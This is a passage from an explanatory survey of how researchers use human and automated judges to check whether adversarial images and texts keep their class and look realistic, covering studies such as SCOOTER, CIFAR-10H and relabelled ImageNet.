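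In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data and ran new experiments with different answer options. The last two rows of the table come from a new experiment on ten of the images.

| Options offered | Average agreement with the classifier | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, with a random alternative | 74% | 50% |
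| 2, with the classifier's second choice as the alternative | 62% | 50% |
| 48 | 10% | 2% |
| 4, with random alternatives | 50% | 25% |
| 4, with similar-looking alternatives | 29% | 25% |

One image showed a fluorescent orange curve that the classifier labelled a volcano. In the version with similar-looking alternatives, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which can contain an orange curve. People could no longer find the answer by ruling out options of the wrong colour or shape, and average agreement fell almost to the level of guessing. The classifier had assigned its label with over 99% confidence, out of a thousand classes that included these alternatives.

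The claim about nine in ten participants came from the experiments with 48 options, where average agreement was 10%. Zhou and Firestone counted participants as agreeing with the classifier if they matched its label on at least two of the 48 images, and also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. Someone guessing at random has a 26.4% chance of at least two matches and a 37.2% chance of exactly one, so the method would count 45% of random guessers as agreeing with the classifier. None of the 335 participants agreed with the classifier on half the images or more. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, this method can show that agreement is above chance, but not how strong it is.

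In the first two-option experiment, Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who scored above 50%, which came to 98% of participants. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post, counts people only if the whole 95% confidence interval around their score is above 50%, which lowers the figure to 81.2%. With 48 images, the stricter rule raises the minimum from 25 matches to 32.

The number of answer options affects how well a majority vote detects that an attack image has lost its class. Suppose an attack turns a digit into an unreadable smudge, and five workers have to guess at random. With ten options, the chance that at least three of them pick the original digit is below 1%, so a majority vote will almost always reject the smudge. With two options, the chance is 50%. If workers had to label portraits as male or female, about half of the unreadable ones would therefore pass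 as valid.

An "N/A" or "none of these" button gives workers an alternative to guessing. Song and colleagues included one in all their labelling tasks, and told workers to use it if an image belonged to no class or did not look legitimate. A worker might therefore press it for a readable 7 that looked computer-generated. It would be clearer to reserve the button for images that the worker can't recognise and to ask about realism separately.

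ImageNet has a thousand classes, which is too many to show a worker, so a researcher has to shorten the list. The experiments by Dujmović and colleagues suggest that random alternatives would make the attack look better than it is. If an attack may have turned a lizard into a chameleon, the options should include "chameleon" and other animals that look similar. A worker who has to choose between "lizard", "teapot" and "bus" will answer "lizard" even if the image now shows a chameleon. The list should also include the victim model's answer, since the study is meant to find out whether that answer was wrong.

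### How many judges have to agree?

Suppose each of five judges has probability $p$ of giving an image the right label, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three of them are right is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the probabilities of five, four and three right answers are 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, which add up to 0.991. The next table compares this probability with those for other voting rules and for a harder image.

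| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 99.1% | 59.0% |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 7.8% |

A majority vote reliably corrects occasional mistakes when each judge is usually right. It helps much less on a hard image, where going from three judges to five raises the chance of a correct majority by only 3.5 percentage points. Requiring all five to agree would reject many clear images too, including 41% of those that each judge labels correctly nine times out of ten. The bird-or-bicycle contest requires unanimity despite these rejections.

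In the study by Song and colleagues, all five workers agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the attack images, depending on the dataset. This is consistent with the reported validity rates of 84% to 92% because, as the table shows, five fairly reliable judges will often fail to be unanimous. To tell whether the attack images were unusually hard, one would need to know how often all five workers agreed on ordinary images from the same datasets.

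If all the images were equally hard, 40% unanimity would mean that each worker was right about 83% of the time, and the majority would be right on 96% of the images. The majority was right less often than that, which suggests that the mistakes were concentrated on certain images.

For example, suppose each judge is right 98% of the time on 80 of 100 images, but only 30% of the time on the other 20, which mostly look like a different class. On average, a judge is right 84.4% of the time. A majority vote of five judges gets nearly all of the 80 clear images right but only about three of the other 20, for a total of 83%. This is slightly worse than a single judge, because voting makes the most common answer more likely to win even when it is wrong. If judges were right 84.4% of the time on every image, the vote would be right on 97% of them.

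Majority voting mostly suits a validity study. If most people see a 4 in a picture that was supposed to be a 9, the picture is invalid, and the vote makes this clearer. But a majority label does not distinguish an image with five votes for its original class from one with three. Publishing each image's vote count would let readers apply a stricter rule if they need one.

A validity rate should also come with a confidence interval, since the labelled images are only a sample of those the attack could produce. If $n$ images give a validity rate $V$, an approximate 95% interval is

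$$V \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 88.8% on 10,000 digits, this gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way. With 100 images, the margin would be about 6 points, too wide to distinguish an attack with 85% validity from one with 92%.

The number $n$ should count images, not votes, because judges looking at the same confusing picture tend to make the same mistake. In the side-by-side comparison by Braun and colleagues, three annotators gave about 854 definite answers on 300 pairs. Treating these answers as independent would give an interval from about 96.6% to 98.6%. They reported a wider interval, from 95.3% to 99.0%, which is close to what counting pairs would give. Neither calculation would correct for a badly chosen list of options, since that would affect every image in the sample.

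### What happened with altered texts

Studies of text attacks show that careful checks can greatly lower an attack's apparent success. Many of these attacks replace words with supposed synonyms, but one turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected that earlier studies had asked people whether two texts were "similar", which they can be even if one word reverses the meaning. When they instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, two well-known attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that means "agree". Stricter limits on one of the attacks cut its success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Among the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested, the share of altered reviews that kept their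 label ranged from 55.4%, little better than guessing between positive and negative, to 87.5%. The search itself also seems to select for changed meanings. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people gave the same label before and after a word swap for 85% of ordinary texts, but only 71% of the texts that the attack had found. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, measured 59% for their own attack and 50% for a competing one. They warn that such rates vary considerably between papers, partly because the instructions differ and some judges are stricter than others, so they consider it most important to evaluate all the attacks in a comparison in the same way.

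## Do altered images look real to people, and can software judge instead?

Researchers who propose unrestricted attacks often claim that people will not notice the changes. Fazlija and colleagues tested this claim for six attacks in their SCOOTER study by asking 346 people to rate how real the images looked. They also tested whether software could replace the raters. Other researchers have used software to decide which class an altered image shows.

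### The SCOOTER study

All six attacks started from the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Each photograph shows only one object from ImageNet's list of classes and has no watermark, filter or other visible editing. The victim model classified them all correctly and with high confidence. It was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. Small pixel changes would rarely fool it, so the attacks had to alter the images more drastically.

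Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the image, making up to 1,000 attempts to fool the model. cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, recolours regions with a colouring network. Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours regions with realistic colours taken from a library of photographs.

The other three attacks use diffusion models. DiffAttack alters the image's compressed representation in a way meant to preserve its layout. AdvPP searches for images that the victim model misclassifies but that a generative model rates as likely variants of the original. ACA starts from the original and searches among the images that a diffusion model can produce.

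Fazlija and colleagues recruited the raters through Prolific and screened them in three steps. Volunteers first had to read five colour-blindness plates without a mistake, since a colour-blind person might miss a recolouring. They then had to pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six attention checks. Three were images so badly corrupted that an attentive person would call them modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited gave usable ratings.

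Each person rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered images that had fooled the model, all made by the same attack. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, unaltered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
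| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Raters mostly scored the unaltered photographs near +1 ("probably real"). The altered images averaged below −1 ("probably modified") for every attack except AdvPP.

### Testing for equivalence

SCOOTER's realism condition allows the two average ratings to differ by at most 0.2 points. Fazlija and colleagues checked it with an equivalence test, as Braun and colleagues did for their altered homework pictures. If $\Delta$ is the average rating of the unaltered images minus that of the altered ones, the test tries to reject two hypotheses:

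$$H_1: \Delta < -0.2 \qquad\qquad H_2: \Delta > 0.2$$

The altered and original images count as equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05. For all six attacks, the data easily ruled out $H_1$, that the altered images look more real than the originals. But the p-value for $H_2$ was 1.000 each time, so no attack passed.

Fazlija and colleagues take this failure as significant evidence that people can see the alterations. Failing an equivalence test doesn't show that by itself, since even a perfect attack would fail in a study with too few raters. But the size of the gaps supports their conclusion. The gaps range from 1.1 to 2.7 points, at least five times the allowed difference. A test for a gap above 0.2 would also have succeeded for every attack, because its p-value, one minus the reported one, is always below 0.001.

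The margin of 0.2 came from a simulation. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 raters at random from each of the first three experiments and recalculated the average rating of the unaltered photographs. In the experiment with the widest spread, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, compared with 0.92 for the full group. The margin reflects how much the ratings of real photographs can vary between groups of raters. It doesn't measure how large a difference would make a viewer suspicious.

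The simulation also understates that variation. Each experiment had only 61 to 74 raters, so any two groups of 50 shared many people. The averages in the simulation had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Correcting for the overlap raises it to about 0.06, which is still much smaller than a gap of 1.1 points.

### Visible changes and successful attacks

Fazlija and colleagues' results suggest a trade-off between an attack's success and its realism, although they conclude that the two are uncorrelated. The least conspicuous attack, AdvPP, fooled the model on 8.1% of the photographs, while the most conspicuous, NCF, fooled it on 92.2%. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and rating gap is 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

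A seventh experiment fits the same pattern. Its attack, GA-DMI-FSA, builds images against a group of other models, with the aim of also fooling the victim. Only 108 of the 2,966 images did so (3.6%). The gap was 1.0 points, the smallest of all, but the attack still failed the equivalence test. Including it raises the correlation to 0.82. Seven attacks are a small sample, but it makes sense that an attack with more freedom to change a picture would fool a robust model more often.

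More elaborate methods did not always look better. SemAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack.

The raters were also unusually alert to alterations. The advertisement read, "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the instructions showed examples of common edits. Half of the test images were altered, and raters could join a leaderboard by answering correctly. They spent about seven seconds on each image. The results therefore mainly show how well people detect alterations when they are looking for them.

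The choice of target model may also have made the attacks look worse. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that fooling a robust model may require more visible changes than fooling the undefended models in earlier papers. They did not collect ratings for images made against an undefended model, so we don't know how much smaller the gaps would be.

### Did the images keep their class?

The SCOOTER raters judged only whether an image looked modified, not what it showed, so the study did not test SCOOTER's own condition that people's most common label for an image must stay the same after it is altered.

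This matters most for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its images as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Such a picture may look like a real photograph but no longer show a lizard, for example. NCF can do the opposite, since it may turn a lizard an unrealistic bright red without making it harder to recognise.

The SCOOTER paper's appendices contain some indirect evidence. Fazlija and colleagues gave the altered images to four other classifiers, none of them adversarially trained. All four correctly labelled about 99% of the original photographs. Their accuracy ranged from 66% to 92% on the NCF images and from 27% to 36% on the ACA images.

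The NCF result is fairly reassuring because a classifier that the attack did not target still recognises the object in 92% of the images, so most of them probably still show it. The ACA result is much harder to interpret. The attack may fool many classifiers at once, or it may have changed what many of the pictures show, and only human judges could tell which is true.

Asking people to label the images would not cost much. If five people labelled each of 500 ACA images, at SCOOTER's pay of £9 an hour and its average of 6.8 seconds per image, the labelling would cost about £43. Screening would add to this, and choosing a class may take longer than rating realism.

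### Can GPT-4o replace the raters?

Fazlija and colleagues estimate that one SCOOTER experiment costs about £215, or $293. They also gave the images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024 that accepts both text and pictures. They gave it instructions similar to those for the human raters, showed it one image at a time and had it return a number from −2 to +2. At June 2025 prices, rating 2,966 images this way cost about $4.90, one sixtieth of the cost of the human study.

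In the table, GPT-4o's rating is "correct" if it is positive for an unaltered image or negative for an altered one.

| Images | People's mean rating | GPT-4o's mean rating | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
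| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o did well on the four attacks that people found easy to spot, but it identified only 29.5% of the AdvPP images as altered. A researcher who looked only at its average rating of 0.50 would think these images mostly passed as real.

However, GPT-4o rated the unaltered photographs at 1.81, so the gap between them and AdvPP's images was 1.31 points, slightly larger than the human gap of 1.11. AdvPP had the smallest gap in both GPT-4o's ratings and people's, followed by ACA and then SemAdv. All six attacks would therefore have failed SCOOTER's 0.2-point standard on GPT-4o's ratings, as they did on people's.

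This makes GPT-4o more useful for judging a whole attack than for sorting individual images. If it finds a gap of two or three points, the attack is probably conspicuous, and the researcher can fix it before paying for a human study. A small gap would be weaker evidence, because the changes could be subtle or GPT-4o could have failed to detect them.

The money saved by using software instead of human judges is also less important than it looks. ACA takes around 2.5 minutes to alter one image, so altering a full set of 2,966 takes about 124 hours on a graphics processor. After that much computation, £215 for human ratings is a reasonable expense.

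### Why image-quality metrics disagree with people

Papers on unrestricted attacks often report automatic quality scores instead of human ratings. Many of these scores compare whole collections of images. The Fréchet distance, for example, first uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of features. It then compares the average features $m$ and their covariances $C$, which describe how the features vary together, for the real and altered collections:

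$$d^2 = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower value means the two collections have more similar features. NCF had the lowest value of the six attacks, at 147, and AdvPP had the highest, at 1,865. Human judges had reached the opposite verdict on both. Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the attacks on eight metrics, giving five points for first place down to zero for last. NCF came first with 31 of a possible 40 points, although people found it the most conspicuous.

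Part of the reason may be sample size. About 2,700 NCF images had fooled the victim and could be used in the comparison, but only 241 AdvPP images had. The Fréchet distance tends to be larger for small samples, even when the images come from the same source. A small set also covers fewer of the thousand ImageNet classes, so its average features would differ from those of the full set even if the attack changed nothing. A fairer test would use the same number of images for each attack and compare each altered set with its own originals.

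A metric that compares each altered image with its original avoids this problem. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 such metrics. TOPIQ, a quality score based on a neural network, agreed with people most consistently. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but below 0.15 for the other four attacks, including a slightly negative value for cAdv.

Some of these low correlations may reflect noise in the human ratings. The ACA experiment produced 2,500 ratings of 1,099 altered images, so each image had only two or three. An average of so few ratings is unreliable, and even a perfect metric would not match it closely. Noise does not explain the result for AdvPP, where TOPIQ's correlation was only 0.10 even though each image had about ten ratings.

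### Software that judges the class

None of these tools checks the class of an image, so some researchers use a second classifier to do that. Song and colleagues built one into their attack, but people still rejected more than a tenth of the resulting digits, perhaps because the search had also found images that the second classifier misjudged.

A classifier that plays no part in the attack should make a better judge. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested this on a reversed version of the usual attack, which changes an image heavily while keeping the attacked classifier's original, correct answer unchanged. Borji tested whether an independent classifier would fail to recognize the object when people could no longer recognize it.

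The main test used CIFAR-10 photographs, with a ResNet-18 as the attacked network and a separately trained VGG-11 as the independent classifier. Five people also labelled some of the images and could answer "cannot tell". Borji repeated the test with random noise of the same overall size, measured as Euclidean distance from the original image (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes).

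| Size of change | Attack: people correct | Attack: VGG-11 correct | Noise: people correct | Noise: VGG-11 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 93% | 85% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 97% | 81% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 64% | 44% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 49% | 5% | 15% |

At the largest change, VGG-11 still recognised 48.5% of the attack images, but people recognised only about 8%. The human figure comes from 12 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 25%. People could also answer "cannot tell", an option the classifier lacked, and they did so 83% of the time. If they had guessed among the ten classes instead, their accuracy would have been about 16%, still far below 48.5%.

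With random noise of medium size, the classifier made the opposite error. At a size of 8, it recognised 15% of the images, while people recognised 44%. A researcher therefore can't correct for the classifier by assuming that it always overestimates or always underestimates how many images people recognise. In the attack images, VGG-11 probably detected some of the patterns that the attack had preserved for ResNet-18. An ordinary attack destroys such patterns, so a researcher who relied on a related classifier might wrongly conclude that a clear image had lost its class.

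Borji also tried CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its results were closer to people's at the largest change, where it recognised 24% of the attack images. But at a size of 8, it made both of VGG-11's mistakes, recognising 66% of the attack images and 17% of the noisy ones.

### Similarity scores from the attacked model

Contrastive encoders such as CLIP turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when a picture matches a caption. An attacker can alter a picture until its numbers resemble those of a chosen caption, such as "a goldfinch". This raises the similarity score directly, whether or not the picture looks any more like a goldfinch, yet researchers sometimes cite the higher score as evidence that the picture now contains something like one.

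Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, checked such scores against a separate ResNet-50 classifier. They attacked six encoders, four of them adversarially trained, with pixel budgets of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255, and counted how often the target class appeared among the classifier's top five predictions.

At the largest budget, attacks on the standard CLIP model reached an average similarity of 0.49, and the target class appeared in the top five for 1.3% of images. Attacks on TeCoA, a robust version of CLIP, reached only 0.32, but the target class appeared in the top five for 29.3%. The evidence of a real change was therefore much weaker for standard CLIP, despite its higher similarity score.

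Within individual robust encoders, images whose similarity rose more also tended to score higher for the target on the separate classifier, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. Within standard CLIP, the correlation was close to zero. In a smaller exploratory test, a longer attack on CLIP raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63 but did not produce more independent evidence of the target.

Yang and Zhou also tested the classifier they used as a judge. They mixed original photographs with increasing proportions of real photographs of the target class and confirmed that the classifier's evidence for the target grew. On average, no attack produced as much evidence as a half-and-half mixture. To make sure an attack had not simply disturbed all the scores, they subtracted the average change for 16 randomly chosen other classes.

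A study of label preservation could use the same controls. A researcher could test a program on untouched lizards, real chameleons and mixtures of the two before using it to judge whether a lizard has become a chameleon. Yang and Zhou claim only that another model can detect the target. They did not ask people, and they list human judgment as a separate level of evidence that success with another model does not establish.

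### Language models as judges

Some researchers now leave the judgment entirely to language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *S1-EC*, used three language models and no people to conclude that 96.75% of their altered texts had kept the original label. *VisInject* (2026) reports checking one language-model judge against a "human" labeller that was actually another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing models' answers can help find careless errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models make.

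Other work from 2026 compares newer models with real people, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a model judged whether answers to questions about images were correct. It agreed with a human judge, who did not see its verdicts, on 99.0% of 300 answers. In all three disagreements, the person accepted the answer and the model rejected it. However, the model was given the correct answer and only had to compare, whereas researchers studying label preservation are trying to find out what the correct answer for the altered image is.

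Models did much worse in *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), where thirteen of them labelled sentences and agreed with the majority of human labellers 54.4% of the time on average. Adding an irrelevant image to a sentence changed about 15% of the models' labels, even though they were told to ignore it. The new labels were no less accurate on average, but the changes show that a model's judgment can depend on irrelevant input.

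The choice of judge can also change the result of a comparison. In *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), two language models scored the same attacks on systems that describe images. They compared each system's description of an altered image with a description of the image the attacker wanted it to see, and a similarity of at least 0.5 counted as a success. An improved version of the attack raised the average score equally under both judges. But the more lenient judge had already counted most of the original version's results as successes, so the success rate rose less under that judge.

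None of these tests required a model to name the class of an altered image. A current model may well do this better than GPT-4o or VGG-11 would, but a researcher would have to show that by comparing the model with people on images from the attack being studied.

### Would a perfect judge already be a robust classifier?

There is also an objection in principle to replacing people with software. A program that could give the human label for every image, however an attacker had altered it, would itself be a classifier that no unrestricted attack could fool, so nobody would need to look for a better one. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) already mentions this problem, noting that machine learning would seem unnecessary if people's judgments were easy to model.

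Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of this for programs that measure the distance between images. They call a distance measure aligned with people's labels if images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes. With $o$ as the true label, this means

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad o(x) = o(x_1) \neq o(x_2)$$

An aligned distance must put every picture closer to pictures of its own class than to pictures of any other class. Anyone who had one could build a perfect classifier with one labelled example of each class, by giving each new picture the label of the closest example. A new picture of a lizard, for instance, must be closer to the example lizard than to the example chameleon. An aligned distance is therefore as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

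A judge that can see the source image only has to decide whether two pictures show the same class. But a judge that got every possible pair right would still give us a perfect classifier, because it could compare a new picture with one example of each class and report which one matched. For ImageNet, that would take a thousand comparisons.

The source image helps a software judge only because a real study needs much less than a judge that can name anything anyone might draw. The judge has to handle only the image pairs that one attack produces, and it may also know the original label and the attacked model's output. Deciding whether a recoloured lizard is still a lizard or has become a chameleon is easier than naming an arbitrary drawing. For some attacks, the judge has almost nothing to decide. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of MNIST digits, a simple rule was enough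 to keep the digits legible.

Another reply is that a judge may be slow. A driverless car has to recognise a stop sign in a fraction of a second, but a researcher can wait an hour for a verdict. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows both the value and the limits of this reply. The proof concerns attacks within a distance $\epsilon$ and a system that may reject suspicious images. Suppose the system accepts and correctly labels every clean image, and never accepts an attack image with the wrong label. It can then serve as a classifier that never rejects anything, for attacks within $\epsilon/2$:

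1. Take the attack image and search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the system accepts. There must be at least one, because the clean original is that close.
2. Return the label of the accepted image. This image is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the attack image, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the original, so it lies within $\epsilon$ of the original and the system must have labelled it correctly.

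The search would take far too long for practical use, so a reliable detector would not immediately give us a usable robust classifier. Building such a detector would still be a remarkable achievement. Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them, if they worked as reported, would imply slow classifiers far more robust than any known, which is a reason to doubt the reported results. The proof relies on a fixed distance, so it does not apply directly to unrestricted attacks, but claims of a reliable judge for those attacks deserve at least as much suspicion.

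The most practical reply is to let software screen the images while people check a sample of its decisions. Suppose 10,000 attack images have fooled a model, and a program accepts 90% of them as still showing their original class. People then label 480 of the accepted images and 120 of the rejected ones, and find that 95% of the first group and 40% of the second have kept their class. The estimated validity rate is

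$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 89.5\%$$

The program's mistakes do not bias this estimate, because people measured them in both groups. The 95% margin of error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if people had labelled 600 images chosen at random from the whole set. The program therefore saved a modest amount of work, and a more accurate one would save more.

The images shown to human judges have to come from the final attack, since an attacker can learn to get past software that worked well before. Borji tested a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary photographs. It flagged all the heavily altered CIFAR-10 images. When Borji added a small penalty for this distance to the attack, the detector flagged none of the resulting images, and the attack still succeeded every time.

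## What if people disagree about the original image?

People disagree about how to label many unaltered photographs. One person may answer "desk" and another "lamp" for the same picture, and both may be right. If people give an altered copy a different label, the attack may have changed what the picture shows, or the second group of judges may have voted differently on the same content. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how much people's answers vary on the unaltered image, and why.

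### Why people give different answers

ImageNet gives every photograph one label, but many photographs show several objects. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled about half of the 50,000 pictures in its validation set, which researchers use for testing. About 29% of the relabelled pictures either showed several objects or belonged to a category with more than one name. For example, most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that chose at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label on 30% of the "desktop computer" pictures. Two leading models matched it on 71%, so they had apparently learned which object ImageNet's labels tend to name. An attack that changed such a model's answer from "desktop computer" to "monitor" would count as a success under the original label, although both answers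 are correct.

People can disagree even about an image of a single object, because some class names overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook", so people who see the object clearly can still choose different names.

In other cases, the image doesn't show enough detail. CIFAR-10 photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, which may not be enough to settle whether a brown shape is a cat or a dog. People may also lack the knowledge to identify what they see. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) discuss a photograph of a snake that ImageNet labels a Saharan horned viper. They traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and established that it shows a sidewinder, a different species that looks almost the same to non-experts. Finally, some judges click the wrong button or don't look properly.

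Adding judges reliably fixes only the last of these problems.

| Source of disagreement | Effect of adding judges | What helps more |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects | The split settles at a stable value | Asking about each class separately |
| Overlapping names | The split settles at a stable value | Merging the names |
| Low resolution | The split settles at a stable value | A sharper image, if there is one |
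| Lack of expertise | A shared mistake looks more certain | Experts or reference photographs |
| Careless answers | The mistakes mostly cancel out | Attention checks |

Experts sometimes disagree about an image's class too. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines skin images that both dermatologists and neural networks tend to misclassify. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the dermatologists' agreement with each other was 0.46 on ordinary images and 0.28 on the difficult ones.

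### How researchers collect soft labels

A soft label keeps the whole distribution of answers, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", where a vote would keep only "cat". *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected soft labels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in a dataset called CIFAR-10H. On Mechanical Turk, 2,571 people each sorted 200 images into the ten classes, with an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check. The researchers removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on the checks, which left 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image.

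Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the images, so a researcher can collect a few answers on every image and spend the rest of the budget on those where people differ. Even a full set of answers is fairly cheap. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, and at that rate 50 answers on each of 500 attack images would cost about $190, or twice that at a fairer wage.

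Peterson and colleagues also used soft labels to train classifiers. Against the fast gradient sign method, five of eight networks did better when trained on soft labels instead of ordinary ones, and one network's accuracy rose from 24% to 35%. But a stronger attack, which repeats the gradient step many times, still reduced accuracy to about 1%. For unrestricted attacks, soft labels are more useful for deciding what counts as an error than for defending a classifier.

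If people must pick one class, their votes may not show why they disagree. A clear photograph of a desk and a lamp may get a soft label split 50/50, and so may a blurred photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog, even though both answers are right for the first picture and at least one is wrong for the second. Asking about each class separately distinguishes the two cases, since nearly everyone will say that the first picture shows both a desk and a lamp.

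Beyer and colleagues used six image models to suggest labels for each ImageNet picture. If all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone, which left 24,889 pictures to check. Five people then looked at each of these pictures with up to eight suggested labels. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was there, "no" if they were 95% sure it was not, and "maybe" otherwise.

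The researchers used a statistical model to combine the answers, estimating how often each person makes mistakes. For animals, they also counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote, because it drew indirectly on expert websites. They accepted 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and discarded the other 3,163 pictures, which had no accepted label. The original ImageNet label was among the accepted labels for 90% of the remaining pictures.

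The share of pictures with several labels depends partly on the instructions annotators receive. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel the whole validation set and found more than one class in 33.3% of pictures, compared with 14.9% under the labels of Beyer and colleagues. They attribute their higher figure to having first asked annotators to label every object they could find. They later limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because the answers depended on how hard each annotator looked. They also found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of pictures that show no ImageNet class.

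The assigned label is even less reliable for generated images. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, recruited 480 people to label ordinary MNIST digits and artificial ones that a generator made by blending two digits. People answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether an image showed each digit from 0 to 9. Each image got about six sets of answers, and in one version of the soft labels an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". Someone who answered "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributed two thirds of a vote to 4 and one third to 9.

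People's most common answer differed from the assigned label for about 3% of the MNIST digits and 33% of the blended digits, whose labels came from a computer model. So researchers who start from generated images, particularly ones near the boundary between two classes, should ask people to label them before any attack.

Crowd workers' soft labels seem to be reasonably accurate when the task needs no special knowledge. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), three experts estimated the probability that an object belonged to a given class. Their estimates averaged about 0.75 to 0.85 for clear cases, 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous ones and 0.15 to 0.3 for wrong labels, close to the ranges expected from the crowd's answers.

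### When more judges stop helping

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates annotation uncertainty, which comes from having few or unreliable judges, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from the image itself and would remain even if everyone in the world judged it.

To measure the first kind, they treat the votes as a sample. Let $\lambda_c$ be the unknown share of all suitable judges who would choose class $c$. The certainty of a label $y$ is the probability, given the votes, that $y$ is the most common choice:

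$$\text{Certainty}(y) = P\big(y = \arg\max_c \lambda_c \mid \text{votes}\big)$$

Suppose there are two classes, and we consider every split equally likely before the vote. If three of five judges answer "cat" and two answer "dog", the certainty of "cat" is 66%. If 30 of 50 answer "cat", it rises to 92%. The extra judges make it much clearer which answer is more common, but 40% of all the judges still think the animal is a dog.

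Stutz and colleagues then adjust a model's accuracy for this uncertainty. With the five votes above, a model that answers "cat" scores 0.66 instead of 1, and one that answers "dog" scores 0.34 instead of 0. With 50 votes, the scores are 0.92 and 0.08. The adjustment shrinks as judges are added, even if the image is just as ambiguous. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that it captures inherent uncertainty only indirectly, and they also test whether a model's top few answers match people's top few.

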